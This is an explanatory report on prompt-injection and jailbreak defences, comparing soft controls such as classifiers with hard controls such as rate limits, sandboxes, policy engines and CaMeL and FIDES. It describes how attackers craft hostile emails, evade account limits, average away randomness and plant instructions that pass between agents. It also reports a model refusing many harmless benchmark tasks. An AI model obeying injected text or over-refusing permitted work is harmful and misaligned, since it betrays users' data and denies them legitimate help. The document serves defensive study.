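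Weapons advice falls between these cases. One person with complete instructions could do enormous harm, but assembling them requires correct answers to many questions. If each answer took 20 attempts on average, eight answers would take 160, and the classifier could flag most of those attempts. A universal jailbreak removes much of this obstacle, which is why Anthropic's bounty focuses on universal jailbreaks.

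People may also disagree about whether a control has failed. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* reports that a supposed jailbreak led the US government to block foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026. Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security flaws but agreed to fix it. Katie Moussouris, who says she is the only outside expert to have read the report, calls this normal defensive work and denies that any jailbreak occurred.

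### Limiting the number of attempts

A rate limit is code that counts requests and refuses any above a set number. It is a hard control on the number of attempts, and it makes a soft control more useful because the attacker gets fewer tries at the soft control's small chance of failure. If the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is as follows.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts allowed | 100 attempts allowed | 1,000 attempts allowed |
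|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A limit of ten attempts protects a model that rarely fails much better than one that fails 5% of the time. It also interrupts an attacker who is still learning. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the median search needed at least 13 attempts for every combination of model and defence, so a limit of ten would have stopped more than half of the successful searches. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, describes 21 scenarios in which an attacking model changes its approach after each reply. The attacking model succeeded on its first turn only 0–1% of the time.

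However, the limit has to apply to all of the attacker's attempts. An attacker who can buy the same assistant can practise on their own account and send the victim only the finished email. Limiting emails from each sender won't stop that, and the attacker can easily get new addresses.

A limit can also harm someone other than the attacker. Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* describes a challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, but the volume of email led to the suspension of a Google account. That would have been enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop the assistant from working.

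Account suspension lets a company act on failed attempts. The code that closes an account is simple, but if a classifier determines which attempts count, users can lose access because of its errors. At a false refusal rate of 0.05%, a user who sends 100 harmless messages a day would trigger a refusal about every 20 days, so a company that closed accounts after one refusal would soon lose regular customers. If errors are independent, such a user would get three false refusals in one day about once in 50,000 days. The errors may not be independent for a chemist, whose questions resemble each other.

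A three-refusal rule would slow an attacker down, but perhaps not by much. In the tests of Anthropic's latest version, participants averaged about 114 attempts an hour, or roughly 3,400 in 30 hours. That average covers only participants who had more than 5% of their requests refused. At a 5% refusal rate, the rule would close an account about every 60 attempts, so the attacker would need about 57 accounts. The seller in Infosecurity Magazine's report said he had paid $4 for grey-market access to Claude. At that price, 57 accounts would cost about $230.

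Identity checks could make each replacement account harder to get. Techzine reports that Anthropic is preparing to verify its users' identities, presumably to comply with export controls.

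## Would a deterministic model make soft controls reliable?

A deterministic model would make soft controls easier to test and repair, but not reliable. No one could predict its answer to a new email from its answers to old ones, and the attacker chooses the new email. An attack that worked once would work again whenever the input was the same.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) takes the opposing view. Guardrails are filters that usually rely on a second model to check inputs and outputs. Red Hat says they add "multiple layers of non-determinism", so nobody can guarantee that they will catch everything. Red Hat also asks why an attacker who can trick the main model couldn't trick the filter too. This objection is stronger, and it applies equally when both models are deterministic.

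### What repeatable answers would fix

Suppose a company runs its inbox assistant with greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels, so identical input always gets an identical reply. An engineer investigating a reported attack can replay the recorded inbox once instead of 14 times. If the attack stops working after she deletes a sentence from it, she knows the sentence mattered. After a fix, she can check in one run whether that exact email still works, then add it to the regression tests. Even Joshi and colleagues, who oppose deterministic inference as a default, accept it for regression tests and for replaying past behaviour.

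Greedy decoding also prevents some failures. In the earlier example where "Sorry" is the most likely first token, sampling sometimes picks "Sure", but greedy decoding never does. If a different wording made "Sure" slightly more likely than "Sorry", greedy decoding would pick "Sure" every time. Some requests in Larsen's tests produced refusals in some replies and full compliance in others. For each of these requests, a deterministic model would either always comply or never comply, but it would be no better at judging them.

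Fixing the seed has a similar effect. It repeats one draw for each input, and the draw may be a harmful one.

### Nondeterminism and unpredictability

A deterministic language model can still be unpredictable, meaning that nobody can tell what it will do with a new input without trying it. It always gives the same answer to the same email, but changing one word of the email might change the answer. Conversely, a casino's dice are nondeterministic, but the casino can predict its profit over a million rolls very well. The domain check in the send function is both deterministic and predictable, because an engineer can read the code and work out what it will do with an address it has never received.

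Testing every input is impossible. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of just 20 tokens.

Imagine two assistants. The first has a 1% chance of obeying each malicious email it receives. The second is deterministic. It always obeys the same 1% of malicious emails and never obeys the rest. An attacker writes unrelated drafts until one works, then sends it to 1,000 people whose assistants and inboxes are identical.

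| | Random assistant | Deterministic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing a test of 300 different emails | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Average number of drafts until one works | 100 | 100 |
| Success rate of that draft afterwards | 1% | 100% |
| Expected victims among 1,000 people | 10 | 1,000 |

The defender learns no more from testing the deterministic assistant than from testing the random one, but a successful attack on it is far more useful to the attacker. In practice the difference is smaller. An email that fools one deterministic assistant may fail on another because their inboxes differ, and some emails fool a random assistant much more than 1% of the time.

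Failed attempts can also alert the company. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack and recommends watching for failed tool calls. An attacker who perfects an email on their own copy of a deterministic assistant may leave no failures for the company to notice.

### Image classifiers that fail the same way every time

An ordinary image classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. It makes no random draw, so the same picture gets the same label, apart from rare rounding effects. Determinism did not make these classifiers secure. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely visible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it. They found such changes by searching for those that most increased the network's error. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer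 from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a copy that people can't tell apart from the original.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause is that networks behave much like linear models. In a linear model, a label's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose a picture has 150,000 values, the weights have an average size of 0.01, and an attacker moves every value by 0.01 in whichever direction helps the wrong label. The score rises by

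$$150{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 15$$

although no single value has changed noticeably. Fixed arithmetic helps the attacker here, because a direction that raises the score once will raise it every time.

The attacker may not need access to the victim's network. Szegedy and colleagues found that a change to an input that fools one network could also fool another trained on a different part of the data.

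### No boundary between instructions and data

Determinism did not protect databases from SQL injection. A visitor's malicious text would run as a command every time. The remedy was the parameterised query, which passes the command and the data separately. The command has a gap where, for example, a name belongs, and the database treats whatever fills the gap as a name.

David C argues that a language model has no built-in way to separate instructions from other text, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, mark the untrusted text or try to detect attacks, but he regards all of these as attempts to add that separation to a technology that lacks it.

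He prefers to compare prompt injection to a confused deputy, a program that someone with less access tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to consider not using a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

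None of this depends on sampling. If hidden text in a CV makes "approve" the most likely next token, greedy decoding will choose "approve" every time.

Researchers are trying to build a boundary between instructions and data into the model. Red Hat describes a technique called ASIDE, in which the application labels each piece of text as instructions or data. The software then applies a fixed rotation to the list of numbers that represents each data token, so the same word reaches the model in a different form depending on its label. This resembles a parameterised query because code assigns the labels. But ASIDE remains a soft control, because the model still has to learn how to treat rotated tokens and may do so imperfectly. Red Hat calls it promising but "not yet perfect".

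### How noise can protect an image classifier

Randomness can also improve security. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for a method that works as follows:

1. The software makes many copies of a picture and adds different random noise to each.
2. An ordinary classifier labels every copy.
3. The software returns the most common label, or no label if the vote is too close.

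The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No change to the picture smaller than $R$ can alter the winner, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

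Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$, so

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$$

On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an attacker could change one pixel value by up to 163, or 1,000 values by about 5 each, without changing the winner.

The guarantee holds because the noise is large compared with the attacker's change. The noisy copies of the altered picture look much like those of the original, which limits how far the vote can move. In this example, a change of size 0.5 could at worst reduce the winner's share from 90% to 61%, and it would take a change of 0.64 to reduce it to 50%.

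On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of test pictures against changes within a radius of 0.5, but for only 12% within a radius of 3. Stronger noise protected against larger changes but made the classifier less accurate on unaltered pictures. Certifying one picture took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certified radius was wrong.

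The protection comes from the vote, and it holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the method works. With infinitely many copies, the winner would be the same every time, so the method uses randomness to estimate a fixed answer. A chatbot that samples a single reply is also random, but it lacks this protection because it takes no vote.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to an inbox assistant, for several reasons.

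- **The vote needs a fixed set of labels.** An assistant can summarise an email in countless ways, and a thousand good summaries might all be different. The software could instead vote on whether each reply is safe, but then another model would probably have to judge the replies.
- **The noise needs numbers.** Software can add 0.1 to a pixel but not to the word "send". It could swap words at random, but the formula for $R$ wouldn't apply.
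- **The attacker has to make small changes.** Someone who alters a panda wants it to keep looking like a panda. Someone who writes a malicious email can write anything.

Even for images, the guarantee applies only to changes measured in one way. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes both extensions to other kinds of change and a series of negative results about smoothing.

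### Averaging away the randomness

Before Cohen and colleagues published their proof, other researchers had proposed random defences without proofs, hoping that a network that kept changing would be hard to attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke two such defences by averaging over the randomness.

Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which measures how the network's error changes with each pixel. In a network with random parts, the gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many runs, which favours pixel changes that fool the network whatever the random choice.

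The first defence randomly switched off some of the network's units. An attack that averaged ten runs at each step reduced its accuracy to 0% without changing any pixel value by more than about 8 levels out of 256. The second defence randomly resized each picture and added a border. Its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and had dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Averaging reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, and the finished attacks worked reliably despite the randomness, since each counted only if it succeeded in all ten of ten trials.

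Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that defences based on random noise often appear strong because they interfere with the attack in this way. They add that a popular checklist for detecting the problem can miss it. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) offers a counterexample, a random defence on which a standard averaging attack had no effect. As the paper notes, averaging isn't guaranteed to defeat every kind of randomness, but one attack's failure is weak evidence that a better one would fail too.

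An attacker can do something similar to a language model by sending each draft many times and keeping the one with the highest success rate. This is slow because distinguishing a draft that works 20% of the time from one that works 10% of the time takes about 200 attempts with each, by the earlier calculation for comparing two versions of a model. Against a deterministic model, one attempt shows whether a draft works. Randomness therefore hinders an attacker who sees only success or failure, especially if attempts are limited. It matters much less if the attacker can practise on their own copy of the model.

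### The case against deterministic testing

*Stochastic CHAOS*, by Joshi and colleagues, recommends testing with many sampled replies and also tries to measure how much risk a greedy test misses. Suppose each sampled reply to a prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful, but the greedy reply is harmless. A greedy test would detect no risk, while someone who samples 16 replies has a 15% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

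They report results for seven models on jailbreak prompts, comparing one greedy reply with eight sampled ones. These are four of the seven.

| Model | Greedy reply harmful | At least one of 8 harmful | Difference | Share of risk greedy testing misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 26 points | 81% |
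| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 points | 89% |

The comparison sets eight sampled replies per prompt against one greedy reply. If every prompt were equally dangerous for Llama, a 32% chance of at least one harmful reply in eight would mean a 4.7% chance per reply, which is lower than the greedy rate. If the risk were concentrated in some of the prompts, the average chance per reply could be as high as 32%. The table therefore doesn't show whether a single sampled reply from Llama is more dangerous than a greedy one.

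Joshi and colleagues also conclude that greedy testing misses more of the risk in more capable models. The last column supports this, but the difference hardly changes from Mistral to DeepSeek. The share rises mainly because the greedy failure rate falls.

It is also unclear how much of the data came from real models. The safety table's caption refers to "our simulations", and another table's caption describes its values as simulated. The descriptions of DeepSeek also conflict. One passage describes broad areas of high risk, while another describes a narrow band covering about a tenth of the prompts. The experiments are therefore weak evidence for the size of the effect.

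The argument doesn't depend on the experiments. If a product samples its replies, a greedy test checks only the most likely reply, while users may get others. If the product is fully deterministic, a harmful but less likely reply will never appear for the exact prompt tested, but a slightly different prompt might make it the most likely reply. A company should therefore sample during testing even if it plans to use greedy decoding in the live product. If it records the seeds and uses deterministic kernels, it can study the variation and still replay any failure it finds.

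### Acceptable odds in cryptography

Encryption depends on random keys, so an attacker always has some chance of guessing one. No company needs that chance to be zero, because it is so small. A 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and someone who made a trillion guesses a second for a century would have about one chance in $10^{17}$ of finding it.

Cryptographers aim for a statement of the form

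$$P(\text{attacker } A \text{ succeeds}) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every feasible attacker } A$$

where $\epsilon$ is tiny and "feasible" limits the attacker's computing power. The attacker may know the algorithm and adapt to what they learn. The statement usually rests on an unproven assumption, such as that nobody has a method much faster than guessing. Such assumptions sometimes turn out to be false, but they are specific enough for other researchers to attack them directly.

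A soft control that fails on 0.1% of test emails has no bound comparable to a cipher's, because that figure is only an average. An attacker may learn from an unsuccessful email how to write a better one, whereas a wrong guess at the key of a well-designed cipher reveals almost nothing except that the guess was wrong.

Randomized smoothing comes closer to the cryptographic standard. Its 0.1% error rate holds for any change within the certified radius, and the defender can lower that rate with little loss of certified accuracy. But the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes.

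A hard control can also have a small chance of failure. An attacker could in principle guess the session credential that Anthropic's fix for Claude Cowork checks. The check is still a hard control, because fooling the model doesn't make a guess more likely to be right.

### How much of the claim survives

A deterministic model would not make soft controls reliable against determined attackers. Image classifiers that gave the same answer every time also failed. The underlying weakness is that nobody can establish a useful upper limit on how often a learned model will misjudge inputs that an attacker has chosen. Nondeterminism does add some failures, because a model that would refuse under greedy decoding will sometimes comply when it samples. It also makes failures harder to reproduce and fixes harder to confirm, so repeatable answers are still useful, especially in testing.

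## How do hard controls limit what a model can do?

A hard control can restrict the machine an agent runs on, the tool calls it makes, or the data that goes into each call. Restrictions on the machine are the coarsest, and an engineer can set them up without knowing much about the agent's task. Restrictions on data are the most precise, but someone has to label the data and write rules about the labels. The differences are clearest in the earlier attack on the inbox assistant, in which a hostile email contains instructions to send messages about an unannounced project to an outsider.

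### Sandboxes, egress controls and credentials

Suppose the assistant can write and run short programs, which it uses to sort attachments. The hostile email contains instructions to write a program that collects the project messages and uploads them to the attacker's website. If the program runs in a sandbox that contains only the attachments, it can't find the messages. If it obtains them some other way, an egress control can still block the upload.

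Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines limit a program regardless of its purpose. To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can deny it. A process sandbox restricts which requests a program may make to the computer's own kernel. A container also gives the program its own files and processes, but usually shares the kernel with other programs. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to break out of the simulation.

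The assistant also needs an access key to read the employee's mail. If code outside the sandbox holds the key and adds it only to permitted requests, a program inside the sandbox can't steal the key. Anthropic points out that this protection works whether the threat is an attacker, a careless user or a model that has found an unexpected route to its goal.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic isolates its agents in different ways, depending partly on whether the typical user can judge the commands an agent wants to run.

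| Product | Where Claude's code runs | What the code can reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | In a container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files that last for one session, and nothing on the user's computer |
| Claude Code | On the user's computer, in a process sandbox | Files it may read, a project folder it may change, and no network by default |
| Claude Cowork | On the user's computer, in a virtual machine | Folders the user has chosen to share, and Claude's settings folder |

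Claude Code, a tool for programmers, originally asked the user to approve every command, file change and network connection. Its sandbox lets most commands run without approval, which reduced permission prompts by 84%. However, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it. Anthropic warns that a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command without the sandbox. The sandbox is a hard control on the commands inside it, but the decision to let a command run outside it may depend on a model or a person.

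Claude Cowork is for office workers, who may not understand the commands it runs, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't rely on their judgement. The first version put the whole agent in a virtual machine, including the loop that passes messages between the model and its tools, so the product didn't work if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the loop outside but kept running Claude's code inside, where the virtual machine still limits its access to files and the network. It also moved locally installed connectors outside, and treats them like any other software the user installs.

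Cowork users can make a shared folder read-only, allow changes but not deletion, or allow both. One drawback of the virtual machine is that a company's security software can't monitor what happens inside it. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic says this is no substitute for live monitoring.

### What would have stopped the credential theft

In a February 2026 exercise by Anthropic, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs because a deceived employee had instructed it to. Anthropic says a human contractor would have done the same.

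Either an egress control or a file boundary would have worked. The first could have blocked the upload to the outside address, and the second could have kept Claude from reading the credentials. Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox as generally allowing reads and closing the network by default, so Claude probably could have read the credentials, but the upload would have failed. Cowork's virtual machine would not have contained the credentials file unless the user had shared its folder.

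Limiting which files an agent can access is safer than limiting which network addresses it can reach, because one open route is enough to leak data. Files have left Cowork through an address on its approved list. An agent can't leak a file it never had, though it may need some sensitive files to do its job.

A sandbox guarantees that programs inside it can't reach files or networks beyond its limits, as long as the limits are set correctly and the code that enforces them has no exploitable bug. It doesn't restrict what programs do with the files and networks they can reach. A hijacked Claude could still damage every file it has permission to change in a shared folder.

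The hostile email can also contain a simpler instruction, which is to forward the project messages with the assistant's ordinary mail tool rather than a program. The egress control doesn't stop this because it has to allow connections to the company's own mail server. Code has to examine the tool call to block the message.

### Checking every tool call

The earlier domain check examines calls to one function, but a policy engine can apply written rules to every tool. Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar are widely used open-source examples. The application describes the requested action to the engine, which checks it against the rules, and the application carries out the action only if the engine allows it.

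The safest default is refusal. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and with Open Policy Agent the author of the rules can set the same default in one line. A Cedar rule for the inbox assistant could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"inbox-assistant",
  action == Action::"sendEmail",
  resource
) when {
  ["example.com"].containsAll(context.recipientDomains)
};
```

It lets the inbox assistant send an email if every recipient's address is at the company's own domain, example.com. The table shows what happens to one call that the employee asked for and one that the hostile email caused.

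| Step | Friday's schedule, to a colleague | Project messages, to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a tool call | Send to maria@example.com | Send to sam@attacker.example |
| The application extracts the domains | example.com | attacker.example |
| The engine evaluates the rule | The condition is true | The condition is false, and no other rule permits the call |
| The application acts on the answer | It sends the email | It returns an error to the model |

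The engine never receives the text of the hostile email or the model's reasons for the call, so neither can affect its decision. The calendar tool could mail invitations to any address, but the engine refuses calls by default, so it blocks these invitations until someone writes a rule that permits them.

The engine relies on the application to describe each call correctly. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports a mistake in its own checker, which looked for addresses in fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". The mail tool in AgentDojo, the simulated office environment, has fields named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the checker missed them.

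Engineers can test a policy engine without fooling a model first. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the malicious tool calls from AgentDojo's attacks directly, as if an injection had already worked. This tests a hard control more strictly than sending hostile emails, because the model can't stop the attack by refusing. Some inserted attacks still fail with no defence in place, for example because the agent hasn't yet read the data that the attack is supposed to steal.

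Rules about individual tool calls can stop many attacks without making an agent much less useful. *Kairos* (2026) tested Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a list of privileges, on AgentDojo. For one of the agents, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 28.3% to 5.4%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 87.0% to 82.1%. Some of the remaining attacks presumably used calls that the rules allowed.

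A policy engine is guaranteed to block every call its rules forbid, provided that every call goes through the engine and is described accurately. The rule above checks where an email is going but not what it contains. If the hostile email asks the assistant to send the project messages to an all-staff mailing list, the rule allows the call because the list's address is in the permitted domain. If the employee wants to send a public brochure to a customer, the rule blocks it. To get both cases right, the rule must also take into account who may read the contents.

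### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along whenever code copies or combines the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) use two kinds of label in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have tampered with it. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

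When code combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read the result:

$$\text{readers}(x \text{ with } y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

Suppose one project email went between the employee, her manager and Priya, and another went between the employee, Priya and Tom. Only the employee and Priya may read a summary of both. Before the assistant sends anything, code can apply two rules:

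1. An action with real consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it.
2. Every recipient must be on the list of permitted readers.

The second rule stops the assistant from sending the summary to the attacker or to the all-staff mailing list. It also stops the employee from sending it to her manager, who never received the second email. She may find that annoying, but the code has applied the rule correctly. The public brochure can go to the customer, because anyone may read it.

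Labels are harder to use with language models because nobody can reliably tell which part of a model's input influenced its output. The cautious choice is to give the output the combined label of everything the model read. After an assistant reads one email from an outsider, everything it writes counts as untrusted, and the first rule blocks most of what it might do next. When Costa and colleagues applied rules of this kind to an ordinary agent, its completion rate on AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

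CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, from Costa and colleagues, recover some of this lost usefulness. Both try to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions.

### CaMeL step by step

Suppose the employee writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for. His address and the document's name are in the notes from our last meeting." Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the system handles such a request.

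1. A planner model reads the employee's request, but not the notes or any other untrusted text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It fetches the notes and tags them with their source and permitted readers.
3. The interpreter gives the notes to a second model, which has no tools. This model extracts Bob's address and the document's name, in a format that the program specifies.
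4. The interpreter stores each answer as a variable and gives it the tags of the notes. The planner can refer to the variables by name but never reads their contents.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the call and the tags on its arguments against a policy. The policy can allow the call, refuse it, or have the employee decide.

The planner's program might look like this, where `ask_reader` calls the second model:

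```
notes = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

If someone pasted the hostile email into the notes, its instruction to forward the project messages would reach only the second model, which can't call the mail tool. The program has no line that forwards the messages, and text in the notes can't add one.

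A better attack would claim that the attacker's address is Bob's. CaMeL's developers showed that this would defeat Willison's 2023 proposal, which also separated a planning model from a reading model. The program would run as planned but send the document to the wrong person. In CaMeL, the address keeps the tags of the notes it came from, so a policy can refuse an untrusted address or ask the employee to confirm it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, reproduces this behaviour in a worked example, where an address from an untrusted email remains untrusted after the second model extracts it.

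Because the plan is a program, code can also check it before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts the program into a map of its possible steps and checks whether their order could break any rules. One rule is that an agent in a security team may not disconnect a computer from the network without approval. CaMeL's own policies would catch a missing approval only when the program reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT catches it before the program runs, shows the planner a sequence of steps that would break the rule, and prompts it for a better plan.

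### How FIDES differs

CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance, while FIDES's planner chooses one action at a time and can read trusted results directly. When a result contains untrusted text, the FIDES software hides that text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

If the employee asks the system to send her manager a summary of recent project emails, the planner makes three calls. The first fetches the emails into a variable, the second has an isolated model summarise them, and the third sends the summary to the manager while its text stays hidden from the planner in another variable. Since the planner chose the action and the recipient without reading the emails, the policy can allow the third call even though the message body is untrusted. A hostile email could corrupt the summary but couldn't change who receives it.

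Some requests depend on what an email contains, such as "add a calendar event if anyone has asked for a meeting". If the planner opened the variable and read the emails, its later choices would count as untrusted, so it can instead ask the isolated model a question whose answer can only be yes or no. FIDES records the type of answer in the label, and a policy can permit the planner to act on it, because a single yes or no can't contain an instruction. A hostile email might still cause the wrong answer and add an unwanted meeting to the calendar.

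### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o against a fixed attack. They left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, which few AgentDojo tasks needed. In the table, a basic planner is an ordinary agent that reads all its tool results, and task completion is the average across the four AgentDojo environments without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
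|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no policy | 152 | 84% |
| Basic planner, with policy | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no policy | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with policy | 0 | 50% |

The policy stopped every attack on both planners. Under the policy, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model. With GPT-4o, FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent.

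The zeros also depend on very favourable labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place the benchmark's attacks could come from. A company has to label its data without knowing where attackers will put their instructions.

Willison quotes CaMeL's developers as saying that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Other researchers have found that it blocks nearly all the attacks but fails many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *Kairos* also proposes a competing system, so both teams had a reason to want CaMeL to look restrictive.

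In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran CaMeL on each agent, without any data policies. One of the researchers had helped develop CaMeL.

| Test | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kairos*, one agent, with policies | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
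| Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |

CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. It lowered GPT-4.1's completion rate by about 40 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by about 13. Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like a security test. On the 45 tasks that Fable 5 didn't refuse, CaMeL lowered the model's completion rate from 91.1% to 84.4%.

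Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before reading the data. A CaMeL agent can take only the steps in its program, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step when it finds it needs one. The planner also has to write code to process results it hasn't seen, so the researchers added a description of the output format to every tool.

Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in a fixed set, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a stronger adaptive attack might succeed. The attacks also all failed with CaMeL, but in that case an attack would have to get around the structure of the program.

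An agent can also avoid every attack because it does very little. *The Same Zero* tested a tool filter, in which a model chooses at the start which tools a task needs and the software removes the rest. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0% of tasks, compared with 86.6% for an undefended agent. When Costa and colleagues tested a tool filter with GPT-4o, 20 attacks succeeded. The filter could not guarantee that attacks would fail, because a model chose which tools to keep.

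All these figures come from simulated tasks. Anthropic's containers, sandboxes and virtual machines are part of products in daily use, which gives much more practical experience with them than these tests give with CaMeL or FIDES.

### What CaMeL and FIDES guarantee

CaMeL guarantees that an agent makes only the tool calls its program allows, and that the program comes from trusted text. Untrusted data can still affect which part of the program runs. If the program alerts the manager to urgent emails and files the rest, an attacker can trigger the alert by making an email sound urgent, but can't add a third option. If the company has written policies about data, CaMeL enforces them on each tool call.

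The guarantee treats the user's request as trusted, so in Anthropic's exercise, CaMeL's planner could have written the credential theft into its program. A data policy might have stopped the theft if the credentials file had been labeled as readable only by the employee, because the outside address would not have been a permitted reader.

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. An attacker who can see only public data learns nothing from the values the agent writes there, because the agent never copies secret data into them. But the attacker may still learn something from which actions the agent takes. For example, if an assistant emails the bank when a secret deal is going ahead and the lawyers when it isn't, anyone who knows which email was sent can tell whether the deal is going ahead. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such leaks would be too restrictive, because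 an agent that had read anything secret could then do hardly anything an outsider might notice. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing.

The proof treats the model as deterministic. This isn't much of a limitation, because the proof can apply separately to each possible sequence of random draws.

CaMeL's tags can also miss indirect influence. Consider this program:

```
deal_on = False
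if ask_reader("Is the deal going ahead?", secret_email) == "yes":
    deal_on = True
```

If the answer is no, the second assignment never runs, so `deal_on` keeps its harmless tag from the first line even though its value reveals the answer. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that their extension of CaMeL inherits this kind of gap from CaMeL's interpreter, where they say Garby, Gordon and Sands found it.

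*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for an example with private notes and a public email. With CaMeL-style tags, the email is never sent, whatever the second model answers. But an attacker who can see the refused calls and their arguments may learn what is in the notes. Showing only the name of the refused tool reveals nothing. A company that logs refused calls should therefore protect the log as carefully as the data. The paper also concludes that tags that track data but ignore the program's branches are not enough for every plan.

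The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The coordinator got the records from a database agent, had a model summarise them, and pasted the summary into a request to a messaging agent. The summary included an instruction that an attacker had planted in the database. Although all three agents followed their programs, the messaging agent treated the entire request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added an email to the attacker.

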